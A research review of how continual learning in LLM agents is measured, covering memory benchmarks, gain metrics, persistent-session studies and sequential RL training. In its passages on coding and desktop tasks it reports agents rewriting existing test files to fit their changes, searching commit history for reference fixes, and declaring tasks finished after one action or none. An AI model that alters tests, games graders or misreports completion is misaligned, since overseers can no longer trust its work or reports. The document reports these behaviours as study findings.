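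Agents in Evo-Memory are told whether each answer was correct, so they can keep failed attempts out of their memory. Storing failures can sharply lower an agent's success rate. Wei and colleagues tested ExpRAG, a simple method that looks up similar past tasks, with failures stored alongside successes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its success rate on ALFWorld was 25%, compared with 59% in the main test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it hardly changed (76% and 74%). Agents at work often aren't told whether they succeeded, because nobody marks each refund as right or wrong.

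*Continual Learning Exam* uses rubrics, lists of requirements that experts wrote for each assignment. After a failed submission, the agent learns which category of requirement it missed, but not the specific requirement or the correct answer. It can then revise its work and resubmit it once. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness with and without this feedback and second submission. Adding feedback and a second submission raised the share of levels passed for 16 of the 17, by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 rose from 42.2% to 47.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 27.0% to 40.2%.

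This is weak evidence that the agents learned from experience. A second attempt would help even an agent that forgot everything after passing a level, and each extra pass gives it a chance at the next level. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the feedback and the extra attempt together, and that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require another comparison, with the agent's memory reset before each ladder. With either harness, Qwen3.8-Max passed more of the first three levels in the second setting but completed no more ladders. To measure learning rather than revision, a tester could give the feedback only after the final submission, so that it could help only with later work.

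In the same exam, a model grades each submission against the rubric. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements in a sample, but a submission must meet every requirement to pass, and each level has about 27. If the model made errors independently and at the same rate on requirements that the agent had met, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time (0.9686²⁷). Errors probably cluster on a few requirements that are hard to judge, which would make the real figure higher. Still, some second submissions may pass only because the model graded them differently from the first ones. An agent that fails because of a grading error also receives false feedback and may save a false lesson for later tasks.

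At the other extreme, the agent sees only the consequences of its actions. In the poker stream, it can work out an opponent's strategy from their bets and the cards shown at the end of a hand. Cohort Studies gives no scores, so the agent has to compare the findings of different studies. Much real work is like this, with error messages and replies from colleagues but no grades. But if an agent does not improve under these conditions, the tester needs to show that the environment provided enough information to learn from.

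### Streams that link tasks but still cannot show learning

Asawa and colleagues argue that their conditions rule out making a stream by chaining tasks from existing benchmarks. Yet the 19 bugs in their Codebase Adaptation stream come from SWE-bench, a widely used set of bugs in open-source software. They chose bugs from two Python projects, with each project's bugs spanning at most a year, so that knowledge gained from one fix would help with the next. But current models may already know both projects from training, which would leave less to discover. Across the twelve agents tested, experience raised the reward per task by an average of about 0.03 in this stream, compared with 0.20 in Database Exploration. Prior knowledge is one possible reason for the small gain. Another is that most of the effort may go into fixing each bug rather than finding the right file.

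The most reliable way to keep a task's structure out of a model's training is to invent it, as with the fictional disease or the scrambled database. Designers can also test the tasks on an agent without memory. Before He and colleagues built their chains of web searches, they discarded every question that an agent could answer in a single interaction. This check goes out of date as models improve, and the agent will have missed some of the remaining questions through bad luck, so the tester should measure the score without memory again instead of assuming it is zero.

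Links between tasks can also be too obvious. One traveller in MemoryArena asks to have dinner with Rebecca on the second day. The agent knows from the request exactly which earlier fact it needs, so the main difficulty is finding that fact. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), by contrast, randomly mixes seven sequences of tasks without telling the agent which tasks belong together. The agent has to work out which past experience is relevant as well as how to use it.

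Using experience on the wrong tasks can lower an agent's performance, and a stream with only one family of tasks would not reveal this. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses twelve rounds of code repair in which several families of problems recur. The researchers kept the agent's learned skills fixed and changed only which problems it could use them on. That alone determined whether a skill that helped with one family raised or lowered overall performance. It also helps if the tester knows the families in advance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) uses a purpose-built stream of puzzles with known types and solutions, so the researchers can check what the agent's memory has grouped together.

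The opposite problem is a link too weak for any agent to learn in the time available. Suppose one of the furniture retailer's couriers delivers late 30% of the time and another 20%. After 20 deliveries by each, the standard error of the difference between their observed late rates is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 14 percentage points, which is more than the true difference of 10. An agent would need about 290 deliveries by each courier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In a stream of 40 tasks, even a perfect learner would often choose the wrong courier.

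Cohort Studies may have this problem. Its 20 tasks draw on five studies of the fictional disease. Each study has its own column names, covers only some of the relevant variables, and has a biased sample of patients. The experts judged that an agent could learn the underlying pattern, but none of the agents did. The agents were at least partly at fault. By the fifteenth task, one agent had seen studies that recorded family history and other important variables, but when the new study lacked them, the agent gave the same three survival estimates for 28 of the 36 patient groups.

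That mistake shows that the agent ignored useful evidence, but not that there was enough evidence to learn from. The maximum score for Cohort Studies does not show this either, because it comes from predictions based on the true survival model, which no agent sees. A better check would be to run an ordinary statistical program on the same studies in the same order. If its predictions improved from one study to the next, the agents would have had enough evidence to learn from.

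## Comparing the agent with itself without its past

Comparing an agent's scores on earlier and later tasks can't by itself show whether it learned, because the later tasks may be easier or harder. In *Measure Learning at Steady State* (Bajaj, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna answered 174 questions about a database of Formula 1 results in one continuing conversation. It got 22 of the first 40 questions right and 13 of the last 40. When it started a new conversation for every question, it got 19 and 11. The later questions were harder, so the drop in score doesn't show that the model got worse with practice. With its history, it scored slightly higher on both sets.

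A rising curve can mislead in the same way. Asawa and colleagues regard it as a reliable sign of learning only when the tasks are about equally difficult, which is rare in real work.

A high total is even weaker evidence of learning. In Continual Learning Bench's poker stream, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds over 120 hands (a big blind is a forced opening bet, here 10 chips), the fifth-best total among twelve agents. But it won 317 when it played each hand with no memory of the others, so its notes reduced its winnings by about 200. Gemini 3.1 Pro won only 76 with its conversation history, but that was more than the 44 it won without it.

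### Gain and normalized gain

To separate learning from difficulty and prior ability, a tester can put the same agent through the same tasks twice. In the stateful run, the agent keeps what it has accumulated. In the stateless run, the tester resets it before every task. The gain on task t is the difference between the two rewards:

gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t)

Whatever makes a task easy or hard for this agent should affect both rewards, so most of it disappears in the subtraction. Here is an example with five tasks scored from 0 to 1:

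| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Stateless score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Between tasks 3 and 4, the stateful score falls from 0.6 to 0.4 but the gain rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Task 4 is hard, and the agent would have scored only 0.1 without its experience. The gain on task 1 is zero because the agent has no past yet, so any gain measured there in a real test is noise.

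Streams use different scales, so Asawa and colleagues divide the mean gain by the most the agent could have gained:

normalized gain = (mean stateful reward − mean stateless reward) / (maximum reward − mean stateless reward)

For the agent in the table, this is 0.2 / (1 − 0.3), or about 29%. Richard Hake used the same measure in a 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students, to compare courses whose students started at different levels.

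The choice of formula can reverse a ranking. An agent that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 has a gain of 0.1, half that of the agent in the table, but its normalized gain is higher, at 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. Both figures are valid, since the gain measures absolute improvement and the normalized gain measures the share of the distance to a perfect score that the agent closed. A reader who has the two means can calculate both.

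Normalization also magnifies losses when the stateless score is close to the maximum. With a maximum of 1, an agent that falls from 0.9 to 0.8 has a normalized gain of −100%, while one that falls from 0.2 to 0.1 has −12.5%. In Cohort Studies, where the maximum is 0.162, GPT-5.4 with a notepad averaged 0.069 without its notes and 0.024 with them, a small loss that normalization turned into −48%. If the agent had scored the same with and without its notes on this stream, its average gain over all six streams would have been about 16% instead of 7.8%.

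The maximum score may be impossible to achieve. A perfect score in Database Exploration requires the agent to answer every question without exploratory queries, including the first, when it doesn't know any table names. In Codebase Adaptation, it would have to fix every bug in one step. Even an ideal learner would therefore have a normalized gain well below 100%.

### What Continual Learning Bench found

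In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues reported results for twelve combinations of a model and a method of keeping experience. The simplest method is plain conversation history, which keeps everything so far in the model's context window until the window is full. With a notepad, the model writes notes that the harness includes in its input at the next step. Mem0 automatically extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after every task. The coding assistants Claude Code and Codex each kept one conversation going and used compaction.

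Each agent went through all six streams five times, except Codex, which went through most of them only once. The table gives the average normalized gain with its 95% interval, and the cost of one pass through the six streams. Normalized reward uses the same formula but always subtracts the stateless score of GPT-5.4 with plain history, so it compares the agents' overall performance.

| Experience kept as | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward | Cost |
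|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.6 |
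| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Plain history did better than most of the systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, its gain was more than twice that of ACE or the notepad, and ACE cost over three times as much. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it beat the notepad by 7 points. But Mem0 tied with plain history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad was slightly ahead with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though by less than the uncertainty in the two figures.

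The agent with the best average normalized gain, 25.4%, improved much more in some streams than in others. Its gain, calculated from the published totals, was 71% in Sales Prediction, between 23% and 25% in the database, spectrum and coding streams, 7% in Cohort Studies and 3% in poker. Sales Prediction has only 12 of the 301 tasks but accounts for nearly half of the average, because every stream counts equally.

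### Scores for newer models

In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain still listed only the twelve agents from June, but their averages had changed. Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain history shared the top gain, 24.1%. GPT-5.4 with a notepad had risen from 7.8% to 15.6%, and Mem0, at 22.4%, was ahead of plain history on the same model, at 18.9%. The totals for the spectrum stream were the same as in June, which suggests that the researchers changed how they calculate the averages rather than rerunning the agents. If so, differences of a few points between memory systems depend partly on the method of averaging.

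Other researchers have run newer models on the same six streams. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports normalized gains for Claude Opus 4.8 with four memory methods. Mem0 averaged 10.3% and ACE 4.2%, and the best of the four reached 12.5%. These gains are lower than most of the June figures, even though the model is newer. Nearly all the gain came from the coding and sales streams. In Database Exploration, where every agent had gained in June, three of the four methods slightly lowered the score.

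*Routed Continual Learning* reports results for still newer models on its mixed stream, which combines the six streams with 97 customer-service tasks from a bank. The researchers compared agents with no history, agents with a single history of all tasks, and agents with a router, a language model that sorts each new task into a group with its own memory. The figures are normalized rewards, averaged over five runs.

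| Model | No history | One shared history | Separate memories chosen by a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.0% | 16.8% | 46.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.8% | 16.9% | 40.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 9.2% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −5.5% | −3.0% | 21.3% |

These scores are not comparable with the leaderboard because the tasks and their order are different. Within the table, a single history of everything hardly helped any of the models, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with it than with no history. With separate memories, Claude Opus 5 gained 22 points. A tester who had tried only the single history would have concluded that Claude Opus 5 could not learn from these tasks.

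Plain history also no longer scores highest on the unmixed streams. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, tested RIKA, a system that breaks past experience into separate claims. It shows the agent a claim only if feedback from the environment directly confirmed it or enough later experience supports it. RIKA had a higher average normalized reward than plain history on all four models tested, including GPT-5.4 (23.2% against 18.3%). The June finding therefore applies to the memory systems tested then, and doesn't show that a full transcript is the best way to keep experience.

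### Turning stored experience on and off

In Continual Learning Bench, the agent with plain history has both its experience and a much longer conversation in its context. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long conversation by starting a new one for every task, so only what the agent has stored in its memory, skill files or searchable session history can carry over. The benchmark has 204 tasks in 26 short sequences, each built around something the agent must retain.

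In one sequence, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in a meeting summary but must not receive the original notes. Later, a user asks it to share the notes from another meeting with "the people who should receive it". An agent that doesn't check its memory sends the notes to everyone, including an observer.

The researchers run each later task with and without stored experience, keeping the model, prompt, tools, grading and limits the same. The quality of the result counts for 80% of a task's score and recovery from tool errors for 20%, but any safety violation makes the score zero. The gain is the score with experience minus the score without it, averaged within each sequence and then across four abilities. All seven models gained when they used the Hermes harness. MiniMax-M2.7 gained the least, going from 0.53 to 0.66, and GPT-5.4 gained the most, going from 0.51 to 0.75.

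| Ability | What the agent has to use | Average gain of the seven models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | a preference, constraint or exception | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Update | a correction to an earlier fact or rule | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Procedural reuse | a procedure with several steps | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Information gathering | a reference stored before the sequence began | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 |

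Most of the gain came from remembering facts and corrections that the agent could not have guessed. It gained much less from reusing procedures, although that is closer to what people usually mean by getting better at a job. The researchers put the relevant material for information gathering in the agent's memory themselves, so the gain there didn't come from experience. The overall gain of 0.24 is good evidence that GPT-5.4 uses what it has stored, but weaker evidence that it becomes more skilled.

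The harness mattered as much as the model. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the model, the gain was 0.13 in both the Hermes and nanobot harnesses but −0.08 in Agent-Zero, where stored experience made the agent worse. Xue and colleagues also use records of what each agent saved and looked up to score how closely it followed the intended route from saving experience to reusing it. Hermes scored 0.64 and nanobot 0.57, so the two agents may have reached the same gain differently.

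GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 generated the benchmark's tasks, which may have favoured them, although Claude Opus 4.6 had only the fourth-largest gain of the seven. A language model grades the open-ended answers, and in a sample of 48, its score was within 0.25 of the average human score only 69% of the time. Grading errors cancel out in the gain if they affect both conditions equally, but not if they are random.

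### When a weak baseline produces the gain

An agent can have a large gain because it does badly without its memory. In Cohort Studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of the twelve agents and the lowest score. It averaged −0.04 with its notes and −0.08 without them, a gain of 0.04. Even with its notes, it did worse than if it had predicted each study's average, which would score zero.

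The same thing happened when Xue and colleagues modified Hermes to make the agent check its memory before answering any question that depends on the past. The gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17 even though the score with experience fell from 0.66 to 0.55, because the score without experience fell further, from 0.53 to 0.38. Normalized gain barely changed, from 28% to 27%, so it did not show a false improvement, but it did not show that the agent had become worse at its work either.

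One safeguard is to compare all agents that use the same model with a common baseline, as Huang and Ma do. Their scores for GPT-5.4 with plain history, Mem0 and ACE match those of Asawa and colleagues on five of the six streams, so both sets of scores appear to come from the same runs. Comparing them can therefore show how the choice of baseline alone changes the measured gain. In poker, Mem0 won 0.61 big blinds per hand. Its gain was −0.14 over its own stateless run, which won 0.75, and −0.50 over the common baseline of 1.11.

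Comparing an agent with its own stateless run isolates the effect of its experience. A comparison with a common baseline also captures any harm or benefit from the memory system's prompts and extra steps, which matters to someone deciding whether to install that system.

Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, so some of the difference between baselines may be chance. Without its past, GPT-5.4 won between 65 and 142 big blinds on the same 120 hands, depending on the harness. The published intervals reflect only the variation among stateful runs, so they understate the uncertainty in the gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poker gain of 33 could easily be noise. Huang and Ma describe their common baseline as an average of five runs, but its values for GPT-5.4 on those five streams match the single runs from the original benchmark. Chance matters little in the spectrum stream, where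 all twelve stateless runs scored about 0.22, because an agent without history can report only the channels active in the current scan.

### What else differs between the two runs

Subtracting the stateless score doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. Experience can't improve the score on a task that the agent already does perfectly or could never do, so gain can rise along a stream just because later tasks leave more room for improvement. Bajaj argues that testers should measure gain late in a long stream, after the agent has finished exploring, and reports that the benefit in the Formula 1 test was largest there. In the first 40 questions, the experienced agent used 1.23 database queries per question and a fresh agent used 3.95. In the last 40, the figures were 0.95 and 5.58. The gap widened from 2.7 queries to 4.6, but about 85% of the increase came from the fresh agent needing more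 queries. The experienced agent was already down to about one query by the second question. The late measurement shows that the benefit lasted, but it is poor evidence that the agent was still learning.

A stateful run also gives the agent more information. In Sales Prediction, each task comes with one store's sales for the past year, and older records are no longer available. By the fourth task, the stateful agent may have three years of sales from two stores, while the stateless agent has one year from one store. Any competent forecaster would do better with the extra data. Keeping and combining the data is a useful skill, but the gain doesn't show whether the agent learned anything about forecasting.

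More text can also hurt performance by filling the context with irrelevant material or outdated facts. Gain is the net result of these effects, so a gain of zero may mean that the agent learned nothing, or that it learned something but the clutter cancelled the benefit. The results for Claude Opus 5 with one shared history fit the second explanation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that the stateful condition may combine conversation history, tool state and a separate memory store, so a positive gain doesn't necessarily show which of them helped. Further controls can separate some of these, such as giving another agent the full history as plain text.

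Finally, the size of the gain depends on what the reward measures. Over all 174 Formula 1 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 74 correctly with its history and 65 to 67 without it, in three stateless runs. This is a small gain, and it could be chance because there was only one stateful run. The reduction in queries was large, from 4.4 to 4.8 per question without history to 1.07 with it. Measured by cost, however, the agent did worse with its history. The conversation grew from about 4,000 tokens to 95,000, and the run cost $9.92, compared with about $4.50 without history. Compaction kept the context to about 26,000 tokens with almost as few queries, but summarizing raised the cost to $12.73.

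## Running ordinary tasks without resets

Continual Learning Bench and PAST-Bench measure learning on tasks that their designers wrote or chose so that experience would help. Experience may not help with the work people ordinarily give a coding or phone assistant. Froger and colleagues took two existing benchmarks, kept their tasks and graders, and removed the resets between tasks to see how an agent handles ordinary work when it stays in one session.

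The closest precedent is *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026), which linked tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld into 347 chains of two to four tasks, again with the original graders. It compared giving an agent the whole chain in one prompt with revealing the tasks one at a time. GPT-5.5 did best in both conditions, completing 15% of chains when given the whole chain and 31% when given one task at a time.

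A completion rate of 31% doesn't show that earlier tasks interfered with later ones. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 63% of the individual tasks in the one-at-a-time version. An agent with a 63% chance on each of several unrelated tasks would complete about 40% of chains of two, 25% of chains of three and 16% of chains of four, which averages out close to the observed figure. Detecting interference would require each task's success rate from a fresh start, but Siu and colleagues had no matched baseline of that kind. They did find one sign of trouble when they had a language model sort a sample of failed chains by cause. When tasks came one at a time, 15% of the failures were mainly due to the agent declaring a later task finished after one action or none, compared with 1% when tasks came all at once.

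### Phones and code repositories

Froger and colleagues arranged GAIA2's 160 look-up tasks and 95 compatible action tasks into 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. Each sequence uses one simulated user's phone and runs in a single OpenClaw session, with everything carrying over between tasks.

The tasks were 420 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 11 software projects in SWE-Bench Pro, with up to 40 issues per session in the order of the projects' own history. The agents used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple coding harness extended for the study to keep its conversation between tasks. The repository was restored before each issue, and the record of past changes was removed. Agents in an excluded pilot run had searched that record for the reference fixes.

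OpenHands' *EvoClaw* instead lets a codebase evolve through the agent's own work. The best agent in its first release scored 38%, whereas leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks. The gap could come from difficulty using a long history, bugs the agent introduced earlier, or harder tasks. Restoring the repository rules out the earlier bugs, and using the same tasks in both conditions rules out a difference in task difficulty.

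The main measure is the sequential gap:

sequential gap = success rate in the persistent session − success rate from a fresh start

The gap uses the same subtraction as gain, with success or failure as the reward. A negative gap means the agent does worse when it keeps its history from earlier tasks. On GAIA2, the gap also includes any damage the agent has done to the phone's data. Restoring the repository on SWE-Bench Pro excludes most such damage.

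### Similar averages, less consistent results

Each model attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro task three times in each condition, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. The table gives the success rate from a fresh start, followed by the rate in the persistent session.

| Model | GAIA2, looking things up | GAIA2, taking actions | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
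| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% → 92.1% | 70.9% → 68.2% | 53.8% → 53.6% | −0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% → 86.2% | 83.2% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 50.2% | −1.7 points |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% → 76.0% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 50.4% → 44.3% | −5.9 points |

DeepSeek v4 Pro got worse in all three settings, losing 5.3 ± 3.8 points on look-up tasks, 6.1 ± 2.7 on coding tasks, and 6.3 ± 7.5 on phone tasks that involve taking actions. The 95% intervals, computed by resampling whole sequences, exclude zero for the look-up and coding losses but not for the action tasks. From a fresh start, the model was within a point of GPT-5.4 on the action tasks and within four points on coding, so the decline was hard to predict from its isolated scores.

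The results for the other two models are most precise on the coding tasks, where the gaps are within about a point of zero and the intervals extend about a point on each side. On the phone tasks, the intervals extend three to five points on each side, so persistence could have helped or hurt these models by a few points without the study detecting it.

An agent can also become less dependable while its average success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent always solves one task and always fails another. Its success rate is 50%, and over three runs it solves half its tasks every time. If it instead has an even chance on each task, its success rate is still 50%, but it can expect to solve only 12.5% of its tasks in all three runs.

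Something similar happened to GPT-5.4 on the coding tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once stayed at 60.2%, but the share it solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% to 36.9%, so the share with mixed results rose from 15.7% to 23.3%. The share solved in all three runs fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, all except GPT-5.4 on look-up tasks. This is likely because the agent reaches a given task with a different history in each persistent run, which adds variation that a fresh start doesn't have. The same request from a user is therefore more likely to succeed on one day and fail on another, depending on what the agent did beforehand.

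### Effort saved, or checks skipped

The largest changes were in how much work the agents did. All three models wrote 20% to 60% fewer output tokens per task in persistent sessions. On the coding tasks, the reduction was 20% for GPT-5.4, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. The agents looked at 24% to 32% fewer files and started editing sooner. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, made its first edit after about 13 turns instead of 20.

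GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made these savings on coding with almost no change in their success rates, which is good evidence that they used what they had learned about each project. A tester who recorded only success rates would have missed this. On GAIA2, the savings began with the second task, long before the context window was nearly full, so lack of space cannot explain them. The savings don't necessarily reduce the total cost, because the model has to process the growing history at every turn. In Bajaj's test with Formula 1 questions, an agent that needed far fewer queries still cost about twice as much.

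However, an agent may work less either because it already knows where things are or because it has stopped checking. *Evolver* (2026), a system that lets agents reuse procedures from earlier work, includes a simple test for telling these apart. It compares pairs of attempts at the same task, one with that experience and one without. Average token use was 24% lower with experience across all 320 pairs, and 17.6% lower across the 265 pairs in which the agent succeeded both times. The second figure is the better estimate of effort saved without loss of quality. The published averages imply a fall of about 36% in the other 55 pairs, which account for slightly more than half of all the tokens saved. In some of those pairs, the agent may have failed slowly without experience and succeeded quickly with it, but in others it may have given up sooner.

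The token figures from Froger and colleagues cover both solved and unsolved tasks. This matters most for DeepSeek v4 Pro, which reduced its token use the most and lost the most accuracy. It committed early to broad edits, and it changed the projects' existing test files to fit its other changes 542 times in persistent sessions, compared with 56 times from a fresh start. Less testing doesn't seem to explain the lost accuracy, since the published averages imply that it spent about two turns per task running tests in both conditions.

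*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found a similar drop in reading among agents working through chains of coding tasks in which they could build on existing code. On the first task, they read 76% to 91% of the repository code they were meant to reuse, but by the last they read 16% to 51%. As they read less, the share of chains in which an agent had rewritten something that already existed instead of reusing it grew.

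It helps to report effort and success separately, because a combined score can hide a trade between them. In Continual Learning Bench's coding stream, Asawa and colleagues give a failed fix zero and a successful one

reward = 1 − (steps used − 1) / 40

An agent that solves every bug in 21 steps scores 0.5. If experience cuts this to 11 steps but the agent also starts failing a third of the bugs, the reward for each solved bug rises to 0.75 and the average stays at 0.5. The gain would be zero even though the agent had become much faster and much less reliable. The small average gain in that stream, about 0.03, could hide similar changes.

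Reusing scripts left on the simulated phones had both benefits and risks for agents. Without any prompting, the agents wrote Python scripts to search and filter the phone's data, and reused them in later tasks. Python's share of Claude Opus 4.6's tool calls rose from 2.1% to 8.9%. The script that stopped fetching contacts after 130 was one of these. Froger and colleagues looked at 1,574 persistent runs in which a script fetched records page by page. Agents succeeded in 77.2% of the runs where the script stopped at a fixed limit and 86.7% of those where it checked that it had fetched everything.

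That difference of 9.5 points is observational, since the agents chose which kind of script to write, and the figures pool all three models and all tasks without adjustment. A stronger model may write more careful scripts and also do better at everything else, and agents may tend to write quick scripts for tasks that are hard for other reasons. The mechanism is plausible, because a script that stops at 130 contacts will give a wrong answer whenever the relevant person is number 131, but how much of the difference it explains is unknown.

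### Larger and smaller context windows

Every model did worse in long coding sessions when given a larger context window. Froger and colleagues repeated the sessions with a window of a million tokens, enough to keep nearly all of the history, which grew to about 900,000 tokens. Success rates were lower than from a fresh start by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. With the smaller window, the harness had summarized the history repeatedly, a median of seven times per project in GPT-5.4's sessions, and losing details to those summaries did less harm than keeping nearly all of it.

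They also tested a smaller window of 32,000 tokens on the phone tasks. Every model's success rate when starting fresh fell by 2 to 12 points, because the harness now had to summarize in the middle of a single task. Two of the three models also wrote more in persistent sessions than when starting fresh, as they worked out again what the summaries had dropped.

The small window affected persistent sessions less uniformly. Their success rates fell in four of the six combinations of model and task type, but rose by 0.4 points in one and by 2.2 in another. The larger rise was for Claude Opus 4.6 on look-up tasks. With the small window, it scored 88.4% in persistent sessions and 82.8% from a fresh start. This 5.6-point gap is the clearest case in the study of a persistent session raising success, but the small window had also lowered the fresh-start score, which was 87.6% with the normal window.

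These results suggest three opposing effects: a long history makes the model less accurate, summarizing the history loses information, and familiarity with earlier work saves effort and sometimes helps. In the coding sessions, agents saved less effort after a summary than before it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50% as many tokens as it did from a fresh start in the two tasks before a summary, and 60% as many in the two tasks after. For DeepSeek v4 Pro, the figure rose from 29% to 46%. Success rates didn't change detectably, so the summaries seem to have removed knowledge that saved effort but not knowledge the agents needed to succeed.

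Froger and colleagues conclude that adjusting the window only trades these effects against each other. But they tested the large window only on coding and the small one only on phone tasks, so neither benchmark covers the full range of window sizes, and an intermediate size might do better on both.

The method of shortening the history may matter as much as the size of the window. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) tested an agent that labeled each stretch of its work as exploration or action. When the context grew too long, a fixed rule deleted finished actions first, since their results were already saved in files. The agent worked through 89 tasks in one session with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with separate sessions. With 89 tasks, though, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a loss the size of DeepSeek v4 Pro's could easily go unnoticed.

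Newer models can also do some of this themselves. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke et al., 2026) gave seven models two tools for shortening their own context and one paragraph of guidance, then mixed tasks from existing benchmarks into long chats. Most of the strongest models used the tools regularly, and their success rates mostly didn't fall significantly compared with the same sessions without the tools. With the tools, Claude Opus 5.5 matched its success rate in Claude Code at 34% lower cost than with a 200,000-token window. Every session was persistent, with no fresh starts for comparison, so the results don't give a sequential gap for these models. But they suggest that a harness that compacts whenever the window fills up may exaggerate how much persistence has to cost.

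### Training without resets

Agents may also handle long sessions badly because developers usually train them on isolated tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. Each attempt normally starts from an empty context. Froger and colleagues developed sequential reinforcement learning (Seq-RL), in which attempts start partway through a session. They applied it to Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters.

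Human annotators wrote 27,000 tasks in the style of GAIA2, for simulated users who don't appear in the benchmark. The researchers arranged these into about 1,600 sequences of compatible tasks. The original model worked through the start of each sequence until its history reached roughly 100,000 tokens, and the researchers then saved the whole session. The model failed about three quarters of these tasks, so the saved sessions contain many mistakes for it to cope with. During training, the model continued each saved session eight separate times, doing the next six tasks without a reset. Only what it wrote in those six tasks affected the training.

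The reward for each of the six tasks, apart from the last, also depends on the ones that follow:

reward = 0.85 × score on this task + 0.15 × average score on the later tasks

Suppose the agent gets full marks on the first task but leaves behind a faulty script, and then averages 0.4 on the other five. Its reward for the first task is 0.91. If it had left things in better order and averaged 0.8 on the other tasks, the reward would have been 0.97. The 0.06 difference gives the model a small incentive to leave files and data in a useful state. Scores were 1.7 to 2.9 points lower without this incentive, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence that it helps is limited.

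The model learned more from the same tasks when they came in the middle of a session. With isolated training, its average score on the training tasks rose from 0.537 to 0.555 (3%). In the saved sessions, it rose from 0.232 to 0.443 (91%). The percentages exaggerate the difference because the saved sessions started from a much lower score, but the absolute improvement was still more than ten times as large.

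To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers trained other versions on the same 9,600 tasks. One got the long saved history but only one task at a time, and another got six tasks in a row but started with an empty session. The table gives success rates in persistent sessions, with the sequential gap in brackets.

| Training | GAIA2, looking things up | GAIA2, taking actions | SWE-Bench Pro |
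|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.9% (−3.5) | 84.4% (−1.7) | 25.6% (−20.2) |
| Isolated tasks | 87.9% (−4.3) | 82.1% (−6.5) | 24.4% (−21.9) |
| One task after a long history | 92.1% (−0.7) | 85.1% (−1.2) | 41.3% (−6.3) |
| Six tasks from an empty session | 90.1% (−2.7) | 85.1% (−3.1) | 36.9% (−10.7) |
| Seq-RL (six tasks after a long history) | 92.5% (−0.3) | 86.3% (−0.9) | 42.0% (−6.0) |

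Training included no programming tasks, so the rise on SWE-Bench Pro from 25.6% to 42.0% is a general improvement in handling long sessions. Late in a session, the original model had often submitted no change and had almost stopped running tests. After Seq-RL, it ran tests in 2.7 turns per task instead of 1.1, but it still wrote about half as much as it did from a fresh start.

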